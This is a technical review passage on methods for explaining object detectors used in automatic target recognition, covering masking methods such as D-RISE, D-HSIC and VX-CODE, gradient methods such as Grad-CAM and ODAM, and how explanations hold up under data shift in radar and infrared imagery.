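# Explaining the Object Detectors Used in Target Recognition, and How the Explanations Hold Up When the Data Change

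## Detectors, target recognition and what an explanation shows

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses machines to find and name objects of military interest, such as tanks, ships and aircraft, in sensor data. The sensor may be an ordinary camera, a thermal infrared camera or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image from radar echoes and so works day or night and through cloud. Most current systems use neural networks, which have millions of learned parameters, and people can't tell from these parameters why a network labelled a patch of pixels as a tank. Explanation methods try to show why. They are needed because a network can do well in trials by relying on features unrelated to the target, such as the grass around it, and then fail when the grass changes.

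### From a scene to a named target

A radar image may cover a few square kilometres of farmland and contain a single tank. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of the classic way to process such an image, which Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre at MIT, proposed in 1993. Prescreening quickly searches the whole image for regions that might hold a target. Discrimination examines those regions more closely and removes false alarms caused by clutter, the radar return from ground, vegetation and buildings. Classification assigns a class to whatever remains, and sometimes a model or an individual identity. Each stage handles less data than the one before but uses more elaborate processing, as the survey *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* notes (El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues, 2018; first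 published in 2013).

The usual prescreener slides a small window over the image and compares the brightness at its centre with a ring of pixels further out. It uses the ring to build a statistical model of the local clutter, p(x | clutter). It then sets a threshold α so that the chance of clutter exceeding it, the integral of p(x | clutter) from α upward, stays the same across the image, which is why the method is called constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection. A guard ring about as wide as the largest expected object keeps a tank's own echoes out of the clutter estimate. If the designer also has a model of target brightness, integrating that model from α upward gives the probability of detection. Lowering the threshold finds more tanks but raises more false alarms. Brightness alone works poorly where clutter is mixed or targets stand close together, and a hedge may well pass as a candidate.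 Still, anyone can explain a CFAR alarm by saying that the pixels exceeded a threshold computed from their surroundings, and neural detectors offer no explanation that simple.

Suppose the discriminator rejects the hedge and keeps the tank. The classifier then receives a chip, a small image cropped around the tank. Unlike in a photograph, the tank appears as a cluster of bright points, with a dark shadow behind it where it blocked the beam and grainy clutter around both.

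The meaning of "detection" varies. Early radar papers often used it only for prescreening, while Zhou and colleagues use it for prescreening and discrimination together. In computer vision, an object detector performs the whole chain and returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score.

### Inside an object detector

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) divides the common detector designs into four steps. First, a convolutional network turns the pixels into feature maps, grids of numbers that respond to edges, textures and larger patterns at several scales. Second, the detector places candidate boxes over these maps. Third, one small network shifts and resizes each candidate to fit the object, while another scores it for every class and for "background"; the detector discards candidates with no class score above a confidence threshold. Several boxes usually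 remain around the same tank, so the last step, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 40 pixels wide and 20 high, one of them shifted 10 pixels sideways, share 600 pixels and cover 1,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6. Evaluators commonly count an object as found when a box of the right class reaches an IoU of 0.5 with the box that a person drew around it. A shift of 15 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.45, so a tank would count as missed even though an operator would probably call it found.

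Detector families differ mainly in how they produce candidates. Two-stage detectors, the best known being Faster R-CNN, use a region proposal network to pick a limited number of likely regions, then classify and refine them. One-stage detectors, such as RetinaNet, SSD and the YOLO family, skip the proposals and make predictions over the whole image at once. Many versions do this from a dense grid of preset "anchor" boxes. Miller and colleagues count 1,000 proposals for Faster R-CNN and 163,206 anchor boxes for RetinaNet on a 640 by 480 image. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad (2025), in *Explaining What Machines See*, rate two-stage designs as generally a little more accurate and one-stage designs as faster. *YOLOatr* (2025), a network for small targets in thermal infrared, is a one-stage design. Transformer detectors, beginning with DETR in 2020, start from a fixed set of learned queries. Attention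 layers combine each query with information from the whole image, and each query then produces either one box or "no object". Because training pairs every real object with a single query, the original design needs neither anchor boxes nor non-maximum suppression.

A detector can miss an object at several stages. Miller and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet on 36,335 objects in COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, and the two detectors missed 28.8% and 32.7% of them. In most of these cases, a candidate box covered the object but the classifier scored it as background. Bad box-fitting caused at most 2.5% of the misses. In the rest, no candidate covered the object, another class scored higher, or a badly placed box with a higher score suppressed a good one. An analyst who has only the output cannot tell a missing candidate from one scored as background, since both leave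 the object unmarked.

### Why a detection is harder to explain than a classification

An image classifier returns one list of class scores, and most explanation methods start from one of those scores. A detector returns many candidate detections. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) represents each candidate as a vector of four box coordinates, a probability for each class and, in some detectors, an "objectness" score for the presence of any object. The analyst therefore has to pick one box and class (the explained detection) and decide which part of it to explain. The evidence for labelling an object a tank may lie in a different part of the image from the evidence for where its box ends. *DExT* (2022), a toolkit for explaining detectors, computes separate maps for the class and for each coordinate. In one of its examples, the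 map for a box's lower edge highlights the end of the object's tail.

Many explanation methods alter the image and record how the output changes, which is also harder to do with a detector. A classifier's score for "tank" is always in the same place in the output, but a detector's whole set of candidate boxes may change after each alteration. The method therefore needs a rule for deciding which new box, if any, corresponds to the old one.

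When a detector misses an object, methods that trace a score backwards through the network have no detection to start from. *DExT* instead starts from the nearest box that scored below the threshold. For one missed motorcycle, that box had a motorcycle score of 0.13 against a threshold of 0.5. The explanation map still marked the fuel tank and the right throttle, so the detector had responded to parts of the motorcycle, but too weakly to report it. D-RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, masks random parts of the image and can explain any box an analyst draws, including one that the detector never returned.

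The box around a detected object does not show which parts of the image mattered to the detection. In ordinary photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues found that a tap outside the box helped to detect the sink below it, and that ski poles helped to detect skis. Within the box, a cat's face mattered more than its body.

### Saliency, attribution, concepts, and whether to believe them

Attribution assigns shares of an output to parts of the input. Some methods aim to make the shares add up to the difference between the score for the real image and the score for a neutral baseline, such as a blank image. The shares are usually shown as a saliency map, an image-sized map of how much each region matters to the explained detection, according to the method. For the tank, it might highlight the turret and the edge of the shadow. An analyst can see from the map where the evidence is, but not whether shape,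 texture or brightness made the difference there.

Concept-based explanations try to fill that gap by attributing shares of the score to features a person can name, such as the turret, the tracks or a nearby road. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) separate methods that analyse a finished network from designs that make the explanation part of the prediction. The concept bottleneck is a design of the second kind, in which the network first predicts concepts that people have chosen and then works out the class from them.

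Any of these explanations can be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, makes the usual distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it matches what the model relies on. Wan and colleagues similarly distinguish "understandability" from "fidelity".

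Petsiuk and colleagues put a blue dot at the top-left corner of every box around a fire hydrant in the COCO photographs and trained a YOLOv3 detector on the result. When they later moved the dot onto empty background, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map for that false hydrant highlighted the dot. The map is faithful to this detector, even though it looks absurd as an explanation of what makes something a hydrant. The detector could still find hydrants without the dot, and its average precision for them fell by only about 11% on photographs without dots. If another method were given a photograph with both a hydrant and a dot, and coloured only the hydrant, most people would accept its map without learning that the detector responds to the dot. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case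 when someone acts on it.

A strange-looking map may reflect a fault in either the detector or the explanation method. The detector may rely on the wrong evidence, as the one with the dots did, and a faithful explanation will then look strange. Or the detector may be sound and the explanation wrong. Better training data may correct the first fault but not the second.

A network's reasons can't be observed directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, such as deleting the highlighted pixels and recording how fast the score falls. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, warns that such proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model. Human judgement is an especially weak check with radar images. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*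 (2024) observes that people find it harder to follow a network's decisions on SAR images than on optical ones, and that shadows and spots of interference influence those decisions along with the target itself. A highlighted shadow might be good evidence, since its outline depends on the shape of the vehicle.

### Data shift

Both the detector and the explanation may behave differently once the data change. Data shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data met in use. The conditions a model learned from make up its training domain, and those of its use the deployment domain. Several forms matter in target recognition:

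- Scene. A detector that learned on open grassland meets streets, walls and many more man-made objects that resemble targets.
- Season and weather. Snow, rain and leaf cover change the background in every kind of image. Even among flat grass fields, the height, sparseness and water content of the vegetation can alter the radar return, according to Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*.
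- Sensor and band. The new radar may work at another frequency or resolution, or the user may move from a visible-light camera to thermal infrared.
- Viewing angle. Radar echoes come largely from corners and flat surfaces, so the pattern of bright points changes as the radar looks down more steeply. Common tests on radar chips train at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test at 15; the harder ones that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) describe in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* go to 30 and 45.
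- New object variants. The same type of tank may turn up in a different version, with its turret turned or with part of the hull under cover.
- Synthetic to real. Developers who lack real images of a vehicle simulate them, and the simulation may not reproduce the clutter and noise of the actual sensor.

It is hard to tell how much a shift in the data will matter just by looking at the images. Miller and colleagues tested COCO-trained detectors on photographs of dark scenes, and the miss rates hardly changed, at 28.4% for Faster R-CNN and 30.3% for RetinaNet. On images of objects that a person held and turned in front of a robot, the rates rose to 37.5% and 48.5%, and the main cause of misses changed from scoring the object as background to scoring it as another class. The researchers suspect that the dark photographs were close to COCO because both collections came from the internet, whereas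 the unusual viewpoints were rare in training. The sets contain different objects, so viewpoint may not explain the whole gap. The change of cause still matters for explanation, because a developer who had studied only the COCO misses would have looked for the wrong fault.

Domain adaptation adjusts a model to a deployment domain where few or no images are labelled. It typically combines images from that domain with labelled images from the training domain.

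### Chips and full scenes

Much ATR research on explanation covers only the last stage of the chain, the classification of chips. Li and colleagues examined eight networks on MSTAR, a benchmark of radar chips from the 1990s, and found that all of them used the clutter around the vehicle as well as the vehicle itself. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* compares its explanation methods on the same benchmark. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) found little explanation work on radar and called it "exploratory at best". In 2025, Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad still described explanation research on object detectors of all kinds as limited.

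A chip classifier has an easier job than a detector. It receives an image with one target already in the centre and, in the standard MSTAR test, assigns it to one of ten vehicle classes. A detector must also locate the targets and reject empty background. If the clutter in the training chips differs from class to class, a detector trained on the same scenes could also learn to use it as a shortcut, a cue that separates the classes in the training data but isn't part of the object. But the detector also trains on large stretches of that clutter as background and can use far more of the surroundings, which could weaken the shortcut or create new ones. Applying findings about chip classifiers to full-scene detectors is therefore an inference until someone repeats the experiment on a detector.

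## Explanations made by masking parts of the image

An analyst can test whether a detector relies on a tank's turret by covering the turret and running the detector again. This takes only the detector's input and output, so it works on a commercial system whose inner workings are secret. But covering one region at a time can mislead. If the turret and the hull are each enough for a detection, hiding either one changes little, and both look unimportant. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) illustrates this problem with a face, where hiding an eye or the mouth may barely lower the score but hiding both may lower it a lot. The methods below therefore mostly hide or reveal several regions together.

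### RISE

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) does this at random to explain image classifiers. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel as the average score the classifier gives when that pixel is visible and the rest of the image is randomly masked. A mask M is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it turns black. With N random masks, the estimate for pixel x is

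S(x) = [ f(I·M₁) M₁(x) + … + f(I·M_N) M_N(x) ] / (N × p)

where f(I·M) is the classifier's score for the masked image and p is the chance that a pixel stays visible.

RISE starts each mask as a small grid whose cells stay visible with probability p. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. The masks are coarse because masking every pixel independently can change a network's score sharply for no meaningful reason, and would create far too many possible masks to sample well.

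In one example, a classifier assigned some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and the researchers suspect that the training data had few black sheep.

### D-RISE, step by step

D-RISE keeps the random masks and replaces the classifier's score with a measure of how well the explained detection survives each mask. Petsiuk and colleagues compute it as follows:

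1. Write the explained detection as d_t, with a box L_t and class probabilities P_t.
2. Draw N coarse random masks, as in RISE.
3. Run the detector on every masked image and collect all the candidate detections d_j. Each has a box L_j, class probabilities P_j and, in some detectors, an objectness score O_j.
4. Compare every candidate with the explained detection:

   s(d_t, d_j) = IoU(L_t, L_j) × (P_t · P_j) / (‖P_t‖ ‖P_j‖) × O_j

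5. Give each mask the similarity of its best candidate as a weight: w_i = max over j of s(d_t, d_j).
6. Add up the masks, each multiplied by its weight: H = w₁M₁ + … + w_N M_N.

The middle factor in step 4 is the cosine similarity of the two lists of class probabilities, which is 1 when they have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. D-RISE multiplies the three factors, so a candidate gets a high weight only if it is in the right place, has the right class and looks like an object. Faster R-CNN has no objectness score, so D-RISE leaves out the last factor for that detector.

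Suppose a detector has found a tank, and divide the image into four cells containing the turret, the hull, the road and the trees. Four masks each keep two of the cells:

| Cells the mask keeps | Weight |
|---|---|
| Turret and hull | 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Turret and road | 0.45 |
| Hull and trees | 0.36 |
| Road and trees | 0 |

Under the first mask, the best candidate has an IoU of 0.9 with the original box, the same class probabilities and an objectness of 0.9. The turret is visible in the first two masks, so its score is (0.81 + 0.45) / (4 × 0.5) = 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.585 for the hull, 0.225 for the road and 0.18 for the trees. The division by 4 × 0.5 comes from RISE. D-RISE's formula omits it, which changes the scale of the map but not the order of the cells.

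The road scores 0.225 even though the detector found nothing when only the road and trees were visible. The score comes from a mask that showed the road together with the turret. The four weights fit a detector in which the turret adds 0.45 to a mask's weight, the hull adds 0.36, and the road and trees add nothing. If the analyst ran all 16 possible masks on such a detector, the turret and hull would keep their scores, and the road and trees would tie at 0.405, the average weight of all the masks. An irrelevant cell therefore gets an average score rather than zero, so a colour on the map is meaningful only relative to the rest of the map. The gap between the road and trees in the small example came only from the choice of masks.

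The comparison of boxes in step 4 matters most when several objects of one class are in view. Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues (2024), in *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models*, tested a YOLOv8 detector on pictures of a robot assembling battery kits, with many identical batteries on the table. They counted how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the box of the battery being explained. It did so for 1.4% of the batteries with RISE, which scored only the class, and for all of them with D-RISE. The test used only seven images, but the difference is very large. A column of similar vehicles would pose the same problem.

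### What the D-RISE experiments found

Petsiuk and colleagues worked with COCO photographs, mostly using 5,000 masks, a 16 by 16 grid and p = 0.5. They first replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones. The maps became unintelligible, so they depend on what the detector has learned.

They then compared D-RISE on YOLOv3 with Gradient and Grad-CAM, two methods made for classifiers that trace a score backwards through the network. The most salient pixel fell within the object's outline for 84.6% of detections with D-RISE, 52.0% with Gradient and 42.1% with Grad-CAM. D-RISE also had the best deletion score, but only narrowly, at 0.0440 against 0.0464 for Gradient. The comparison favours D-RISE somewhat, because the other two methods explained only the class score while the deletion test also measured the position of the box. Checking whether the most salient pixel falls within the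 outline is a fair test only if the detector uses the object and ignores its surroundings.

To study context, the researchers cropped the saliency map around every detection of a class, resized the crops and averaged them. For people, the average map was brightest on the upper body. For giraffes, it covered the whole animal. For sinks, it had a bright area above the box, where the tap helped the detector. The researchers noticed only then that COCO's annotators had not labelled the tap as part of the sink. Some of the apparent reliance on context was therefore due to where the annotators had drawn the box. Annotators face similar choices in target recognition, such as whether a box around a tank in a radar image should include its shadow.

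When a detector makes an error, D-RISE can produce one map for the correct answer and another for the detector's answer, and comparing them can suggest the cause. In one photograph, an umbrella's handle had stretched the bounding box. In another, the surroundings of a television had led the detector to label it a microwave. When the detector missed a backpack, the map still highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues infer that the detector had picked up useful features but lost the object at a later step, perhaps in non-maximum suppression. A map without any clear region would instead suggest that the detector had never learned the features. These are interpretations of single images. Painting out the umbrella's handle and running the detector again would test the first one more directly.

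In the second half of the experiment with dots on fire hydrants, the researchers put a yellow marker at the top-right corner of every stop sign in the training data. In one picture, the trained detector found a real stop sign and a false one. The D-RISE map for the real sign highlighted the sign, and the map for the false one highlighted the marker. The average map for stop signs also had a bright patch in the top-right corner. A developer who saw that patch could have suspected a shortcut before the detector raised any false alarms.

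Finally, 32 online workers compared maps from YOLOv3 with maps from a smaller and much less accurate version, for 242 objects that both detectors had found correctly. They preferred the better detector's map in 50.2% of responses and the weaker one's in 27.4%. The result suggests that people can learn something about a detector's quality from its maps. But the test measures how plausible the maps look, so a detector that used a sensible-looking but wrong cue could do well on it.

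### Segment-shaped masks and dependence measures

D-RISE's rectangular cells cut across objects. Andres and colleagues propose D-MFPP, which divides the image into segments of similar pixels at several scales and hides random sets of segments. It scores the results as D-RISE does. A segment may follow the outline of a hull, so D-MFPP might need fewer masks to find the hull.

D-MFPP's measured gain over D-RISE is small and disappears as the number of masks grows. Andres and colleagues used a deletion score that counts only boxes overlapping the explained one, and lower scores are better. On pictures of a workspace shared by people and a robot arm, D-MFPP scored 0.051 and D-RISE 0.070 with 500 masks, but with 10,000 masks D-MFPP scored 0.047 and D-RISE 0.039. The battery pictures showed the same pattern. D-MFPP scored 0.071 and D-RISE 0.078 with 500 masks, and 0.041 and 0.034 with 10,000. D-MFPP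 did keep more of its saliency inside the object's box, 16% against 11% for D-RISE in the workspace. Andres and colleagues think that D-MFPP's segments sometimes join important pixels to unimportant ones, which would explain why it does worse than D-RISE with many masks.

These results come from the seven battery images and a workspace set of 96 images, only 18 of which were for testing. The YOLOv8 software outputs only the top class for each box, so the researchers dropped the class term from the similarity. A masked image would therefore have received a high weight even if the detector had labeled a battery as a different part in the same place. An analyst who treats a commercial detector as a black box may have to accept the same compromise.

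Novello and colleagues keep simple grid masks and change how the scores are combined. Their measure is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), and D-HSIC is the version for detectors. For each patch, it asks whether the detector's response depends statistically on whether the patch is visible. In the usual estimate, K is a table that records, for every pair of masks, whether they treat the patch in the same way, and L is a table that records how similar the two responses were. With n masks, the estimate is

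HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

where H is a matrix that subtracts the averages. If pairs of masks that agree about the turret also tend to produce similar responses, the turret gets a high value. A patch with no effect gets a value near zero, instead of the average score it gets from D-RISE, so the road and trees in the tank example would drop out of the map. The value has no sign, however. A patch that weakens the detection may score as highly as one that supports it.

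Novello and colleagues compared D-HSIC with D-RISE on 1,000 COCO images, using YOLOv4 as the detector. D-HSIC took 34 seconds per image and D-RISE took 155, mainly because D-HSIC used 764 masks instead of 5,000. The faithfulness results were mixed. D-HSIC scored higher on insertion (0.658 against 0.634), which measures how quickly the detection returns as the most salient pixels are added to an empty image. It also scored higher (0.568 against 0.442) on a test of whether the map predicts how much the detection weakens when random sets of pixels are hidden. It did worse on deletion (0.088 against 0.074), where lower is better.

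One of their images shows a zebra that the detector had labelled as a cat. The D-HSIC map highlighted an actual cat in the bottom right corner. D-RISE did not highlight the cat, even with many more masks and other grid sizes.

### Joint contributions of patches

Some evidence works only in combination. A shape in a field might count as a tank only if both a turret and tracks are visible, and a method that scores each patch separately can understate both. The usual measure of this effect for two patches i and j is their interaction:

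I = f({i, j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅)

Here f is the detector's response when only the listed patches are visible. In the tank example, the response to an empty image is zero, so the interaction of turret and hull is 0.81 − 0.45 − 0.36 = 0, which means their separate contributions add up to the joint response. A positive value would mean that the turret and hull together raise the response by more than the sum of their separate contributions.

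VX-CODE takes these effects into account by building the explanation patch by patch. In *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) start from an empty image and repeatedly add the patch that, combined with those already there, most improves the match with the explained detection, until the image is complete. A second version starts from the whole image and removes patches. The method can also try patches in pairs or threes, which helps at the beginning, when one patch on an empty image may produce almost no response.

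VX-CODE scored much better than D-RISE. On COCO images with DETR, it raised the insertion score from 0.839 to 0.904 and lowered the deletion score from 0.149 to 0.053. With Faster R-CNN, the insertion score rose from 0.867 to 0.912 and the deletion score fell from 0.152 to 0.072. But at every step VX-CODE picks the patch that most affects the response these tests measure, so its good scores are partly a result of its design. On the PASCAL VOC photographs with Faster R-CNN, SSGrad-CAM++, a gradient-based method, had a better insertion score than VX-CODE.

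A test with a planted shortcut is more informative. Yamauchi and colleagues trained DETR on images in which a square marker stood just outside the top-right corner of each labelled object. They also included objects without a marker and treated them as background, so training strongly favoured using both the marker and the object. The detector's mean average precision was 83.4% on test images with markers and 34.7% on images without them. D-RISE highlighted only the marker, while VX-CODE highlighted both the marker and the object. An analyst with only the D-RISE map might have concluded that the detector did not use the object. D-RISE still had slightly better deletion scores, because removing either cue is enough to make the detection fail. A map that shows only one cue therefore does well on deletion, but it must show both to do well on insertion.

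The same contrast appeared in some of the detector's ordinary errors. DETR had labelled one dog as a bird, and VX-CODE identified the sky as part of the reason. On 200 misclassified objects, VX-CODE had an insertion score of 0.707, against 0.627 for D-RISE. On 200 badly placed boxes, the scores were closer, at 0.780 and 0.759.

### Explaining a radar detector's uncertainty

D-RISE, D-MFPP, D-HSIC and VX-CODE were all developed on ordinary camera images, whereas U-RISE is for radar and explains a detector's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Exploration*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) build Bayesian detectors, which predict each target's class and position and estimate the uncertainty of both predictions. U-RISE then hides parts of the SAR image and attributes changes in that uncertainty to the radar echoes, which can either cause uncertainty or give a reason to trust the detection.

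This may be more useful than a map of the evidence for "tank" to an operator, who presumably needs most help with the doubtful cases. Huang and colleagues report that their Bayesian detector outperformed its ordinary counterpart, but better detection doesn't show that the maps are faithful. They also describe the explanations as intuitive, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

### Where masking breaks down

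Masking methods have trouble with small objects because a single grid cell can cover the whole object. On an image of 1,280 by 720 pixels, each cell of a 16 by 16 grid is 80 pixels wide and 45 high. A distant tank 40 pixels wide and 20 high fits inside one cell, so most masks hide all of it or none of it, and the map can hardly separate the turret from the hull. A 30 by 30 grid has cells of about 42 by 24 pixels, still slightly larger than the tank. When Petsiuk and colleagues used this finer grid with D-RISE, the maps had more speckle, because finer grids need more masks. VX-CODE uses smaller patches for smaller objects, but even its finest patches would measure about 53 by 30 pixels on this image. For small objects, it also ignores patches more than a seventh of the image's width or height from the box, so it cannot reveal a cue further away.

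Coarse masks may still show that a small object matters. Andres and colleagues compared D-RISE with LIME, which hides segments and fits a simple linear model to the results, and found D-RISE less sensitive to object size. On the robot's gripper, a small object, the ordinary deletion score was 0.278 for D-RISE and 0.469 for LIME. They also had the opposite problem, with masks much smaller than the object. Sliding a square of 32 or 64 pixels across the workspace images produced no explanation for the people in them.

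Random masks also make the map vary from run to run. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, the score of a cell that is visible half the time has a standard error of about 0.006 with 5,000 masks and 0.02 with 500. This error doesn't matter for a cell that stands out clearly, but it can reorder weak ones, and a faintly highlighted patch of road may be noise. Some published comparisons may also be affected. D-MFPP's deletion score in the robot workspace got worse when the number of masks rose from 500 to 1,000, then improved again at 5,000, which looks more like chance than a real effect. Novello and colleagues compared maps from a classifier with reference maps made from 13,000 samples, and HSIC approached its reference much faster than RISE did. Using the same random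 masks every time makes a map repeatable but not more accurate.

The computing cost comes from running the detector again for every mask. *A Comparison of Deep Saliency Map Generators on Multispectral Data* (2021) gives this as the reason why RISE costs far more than Grad-CAM. The published times come from different processors, so only the two YOLOv4 rows below allow a direct comparison:

| Method and detector | Masks | Time | Processor | Source |
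|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE, YOLOv3 | 5,000 | 70 s per image | Tesla V100 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| D-RISE, Faster R-CNN | 5,000 | 170 s per image | Tesla V100 | Petsiuk and colleagues |
| D-RISE, YOLOv4 | 5,000 | 155 s per image | RTX 3080 | Novello and colleagues |
| D-HSIC, YOLOv4 | 764 | 34 s per image | RTX 3080 | Novello and colleagues |
| VX-CODE in pairs, DETR | varies | 96 s per detection | RTX A6000 | Yamauchi and colleagues |

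D-RISE can explain every detection in an image from the same set of detector runs, whereas VX-CODE has to start again for each one. When VX-CODE adds single patches from an 8 by 8 grid, it needs 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs per detection. Trying pairs of patches took 768 seconds per detection until Yamauchi and colleagues limited the pair search to the 30 most promising patches and to the early steps, which cut the time to 96 seconds with almost no change in the scores. These times are acceptable for studying failures after a trial but too slow for live video, since a camera running at 25 frames per second records 1,750 frames in the 70 seconds that D-RISE needs for one image.

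A half-blackened image is unlike anything in the detector's training data, and this problem is the hardest to measure. A drop in the detector's response may mean that the mask removed evidence, or only that the black areas disrupted the detector. Petsiuk and colleagues discuss a related risk in the RISE paper. When a test adds the most salient pixels step by step to a blank canvas, a classifier might mistake an oval region for a balloon. They therefore start that test from a blurred image, which avoids the hard edges. When they remove pixels, they fill the gaps with a constant value instead, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For VX-CODE, Yamauchi and colleagues found that black and blurred patches gave nearly identical test scores. This is some reassurance for photographs, although both kinds of image are artificial.

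Masking may cause more problems in SAR images, where a black patch resembles a radar shadow, which the detector may already use as evidence. Blacking out the grass beside a tank might therefore add false evidence as well as remove clutter. Filling the hidden area with clutter sampled from elsewhere in the scene seems better, but it could introduce new cues, so an analyst would need to check whether the map changes with the fill.

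## Explanations from gradients, activations and attention

An analyst with access to a detector's internals can explain a detection without masking parts of the image. Running the detector once on the unaltered image produces thousands of intermediate numbers, and the analyst can work back through them from the detection to the pixels. This usually takes well under a second. But the methods differ in which of these numbers they use, and some of the numbers have little to do with the detection.

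### Gradients at the pixels

The simplest method takes an image and one number Y from the network's output, such as the score for "tank". It computes the gradient ∂Y/∂x for every pixel value x, using the same backward pass that trains the network. In the usual version, which Gwon and Howell (2023) describe in *ODSmoothGrad*, the analyst starts from the score before the network converts it into a probability. Taking the absolute value of each gradient and keeping the largest value across the three colour channels gives a saliency map with one value per pixel.

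A gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter, which may differ from how much the pixel contributed. Suppose the tank score rises from 0 to 1 as the turret's brightness x rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for any higher x. If x = 2 in the image, a small change in brightness has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would be 0 without the turret. This problem is called saturation.

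Integrated gradients deal with saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline image x′ to the real image x:

IG(x_i) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂Y/∂x_i at (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the turret example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the change in brightness, 2, gives the turret a share of 1, which is the whole score. In general, the shares add up to the difference between the scores for the real image and the baseline. The standard baseline is a black image, as Hogan and Aouf (2025) note in *DetDSHAP*. That could be a poor choice for radar, because a black pixel gets a share of zero when x_i − x′_i is zero. The dark pixels of a tank's shadow would then be missing from the map even if the detector relied on them.

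Gradient maps also look grainy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the maps:

M_smooth(x) = [ M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + ε_n) ] / n

where M is the gradient map and each ε is a fresh sample of noise with standard deviation σ. Grain that changes from copy to copy averages out. Gwon and Howell use 20 copies and σ = 0.05.

ODSmoothGrad produces five maps for each detection, one for the class score and one for each side of the box. For example, the gradient of x_min, the position of the left side of a tank's box, shows which pixels would move that side if they changed slightly. Taking the absolute value hides whether they would move it left or right. Because the noise also shifts the boxes, ODSmoothGrad has to find the same detection in each noisy copy, and it matches two boxes if their IoU is at least 0.7.

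Gwon and Howell tested the box maps on COCO detections from RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN with scores above 0.9. They divided each object's outline into thirds and measured where the map for each side of the box fell. For the left side, for example, they measured how much of the map fell in the left third and how much in the middle. They report a large overlap with the correct third. They attribute some of the low values to inaccurate outlines and others to maps that highlighted features unrelated to the detected class. However, a detector might use a wall next to the object to place the left side of the box, and a map that correctly highlighted the wall would score badly. Changing the highlighted pixels and checking whether that side of the box moved would have been a better test of faithfulness.

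### One weight per channel or one per location

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer instead of continuing to the pixels. Such a layer consists of many channels, and each channel A_k is a grid of activations that might respond to, for example, turret-like shapes. Grad-CAM gives every channel one weight and adds the channels up:

w_k = average over all locations (i, j) of ∂Y/∂A_ijk

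H_ij = ReLU( Σ_k w_k A_ijk )

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map H contains only evidence for the detection. Software then enlarges this small map to the size of the image.

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, trace Grad-CAM's main weakness on detectors to the first line, where gradients are averaged over locations. Suppose a layer has four locations and one channel, with an activation of 4 at both the left and right tanks and 0 elsewhere. The analyst wants to explain the left tank's score, which has a gradient of 0.8 at that tank's location and 0 at the other three. The average gradient is 0.2, so Grad-CAM assigns 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to both tanks, even though the gradient was nonzero only at the left one.

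ODAM (gradient-weighted Object Detector Activation Maps) keeps a separate weight for each location:

H = ReLU( Σ_k Φ(∂Y/∂A_k) ∘ A_k )

Here ∘ means location-by-location multiplication, and Φ is a slight blur that reduces noise and whose width depends on the object's size. Without the blur, the left tank in the example gets 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the right tank gets 0. Y can also be a box coordinate. In the examples that Zhao and Chan examined, class maps concentrated on the middle of the object and coordinate maps on its extent.

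Zhao and Chan compared the maps on COCO with FCOS, a one-stage detector, using only detections that fitted the object closely. ODAM had the best insertion score, 50.3, against 43.4 for D-RISE and 36.8 for Grad-CAM. On deletion, where lower is better, ODAM's 72.7 was barely different from D-RISE's 73.4, while Grad-CAM scored 92.8. ODAM had a larger advantage in keeping saliency off the wrong objects. Of all the saliency inside any object's box, 35% lay in the boxes of objects other than the one being explained with ODAM, compared with 71% with D-RISE and 77% with Grad-CAM.

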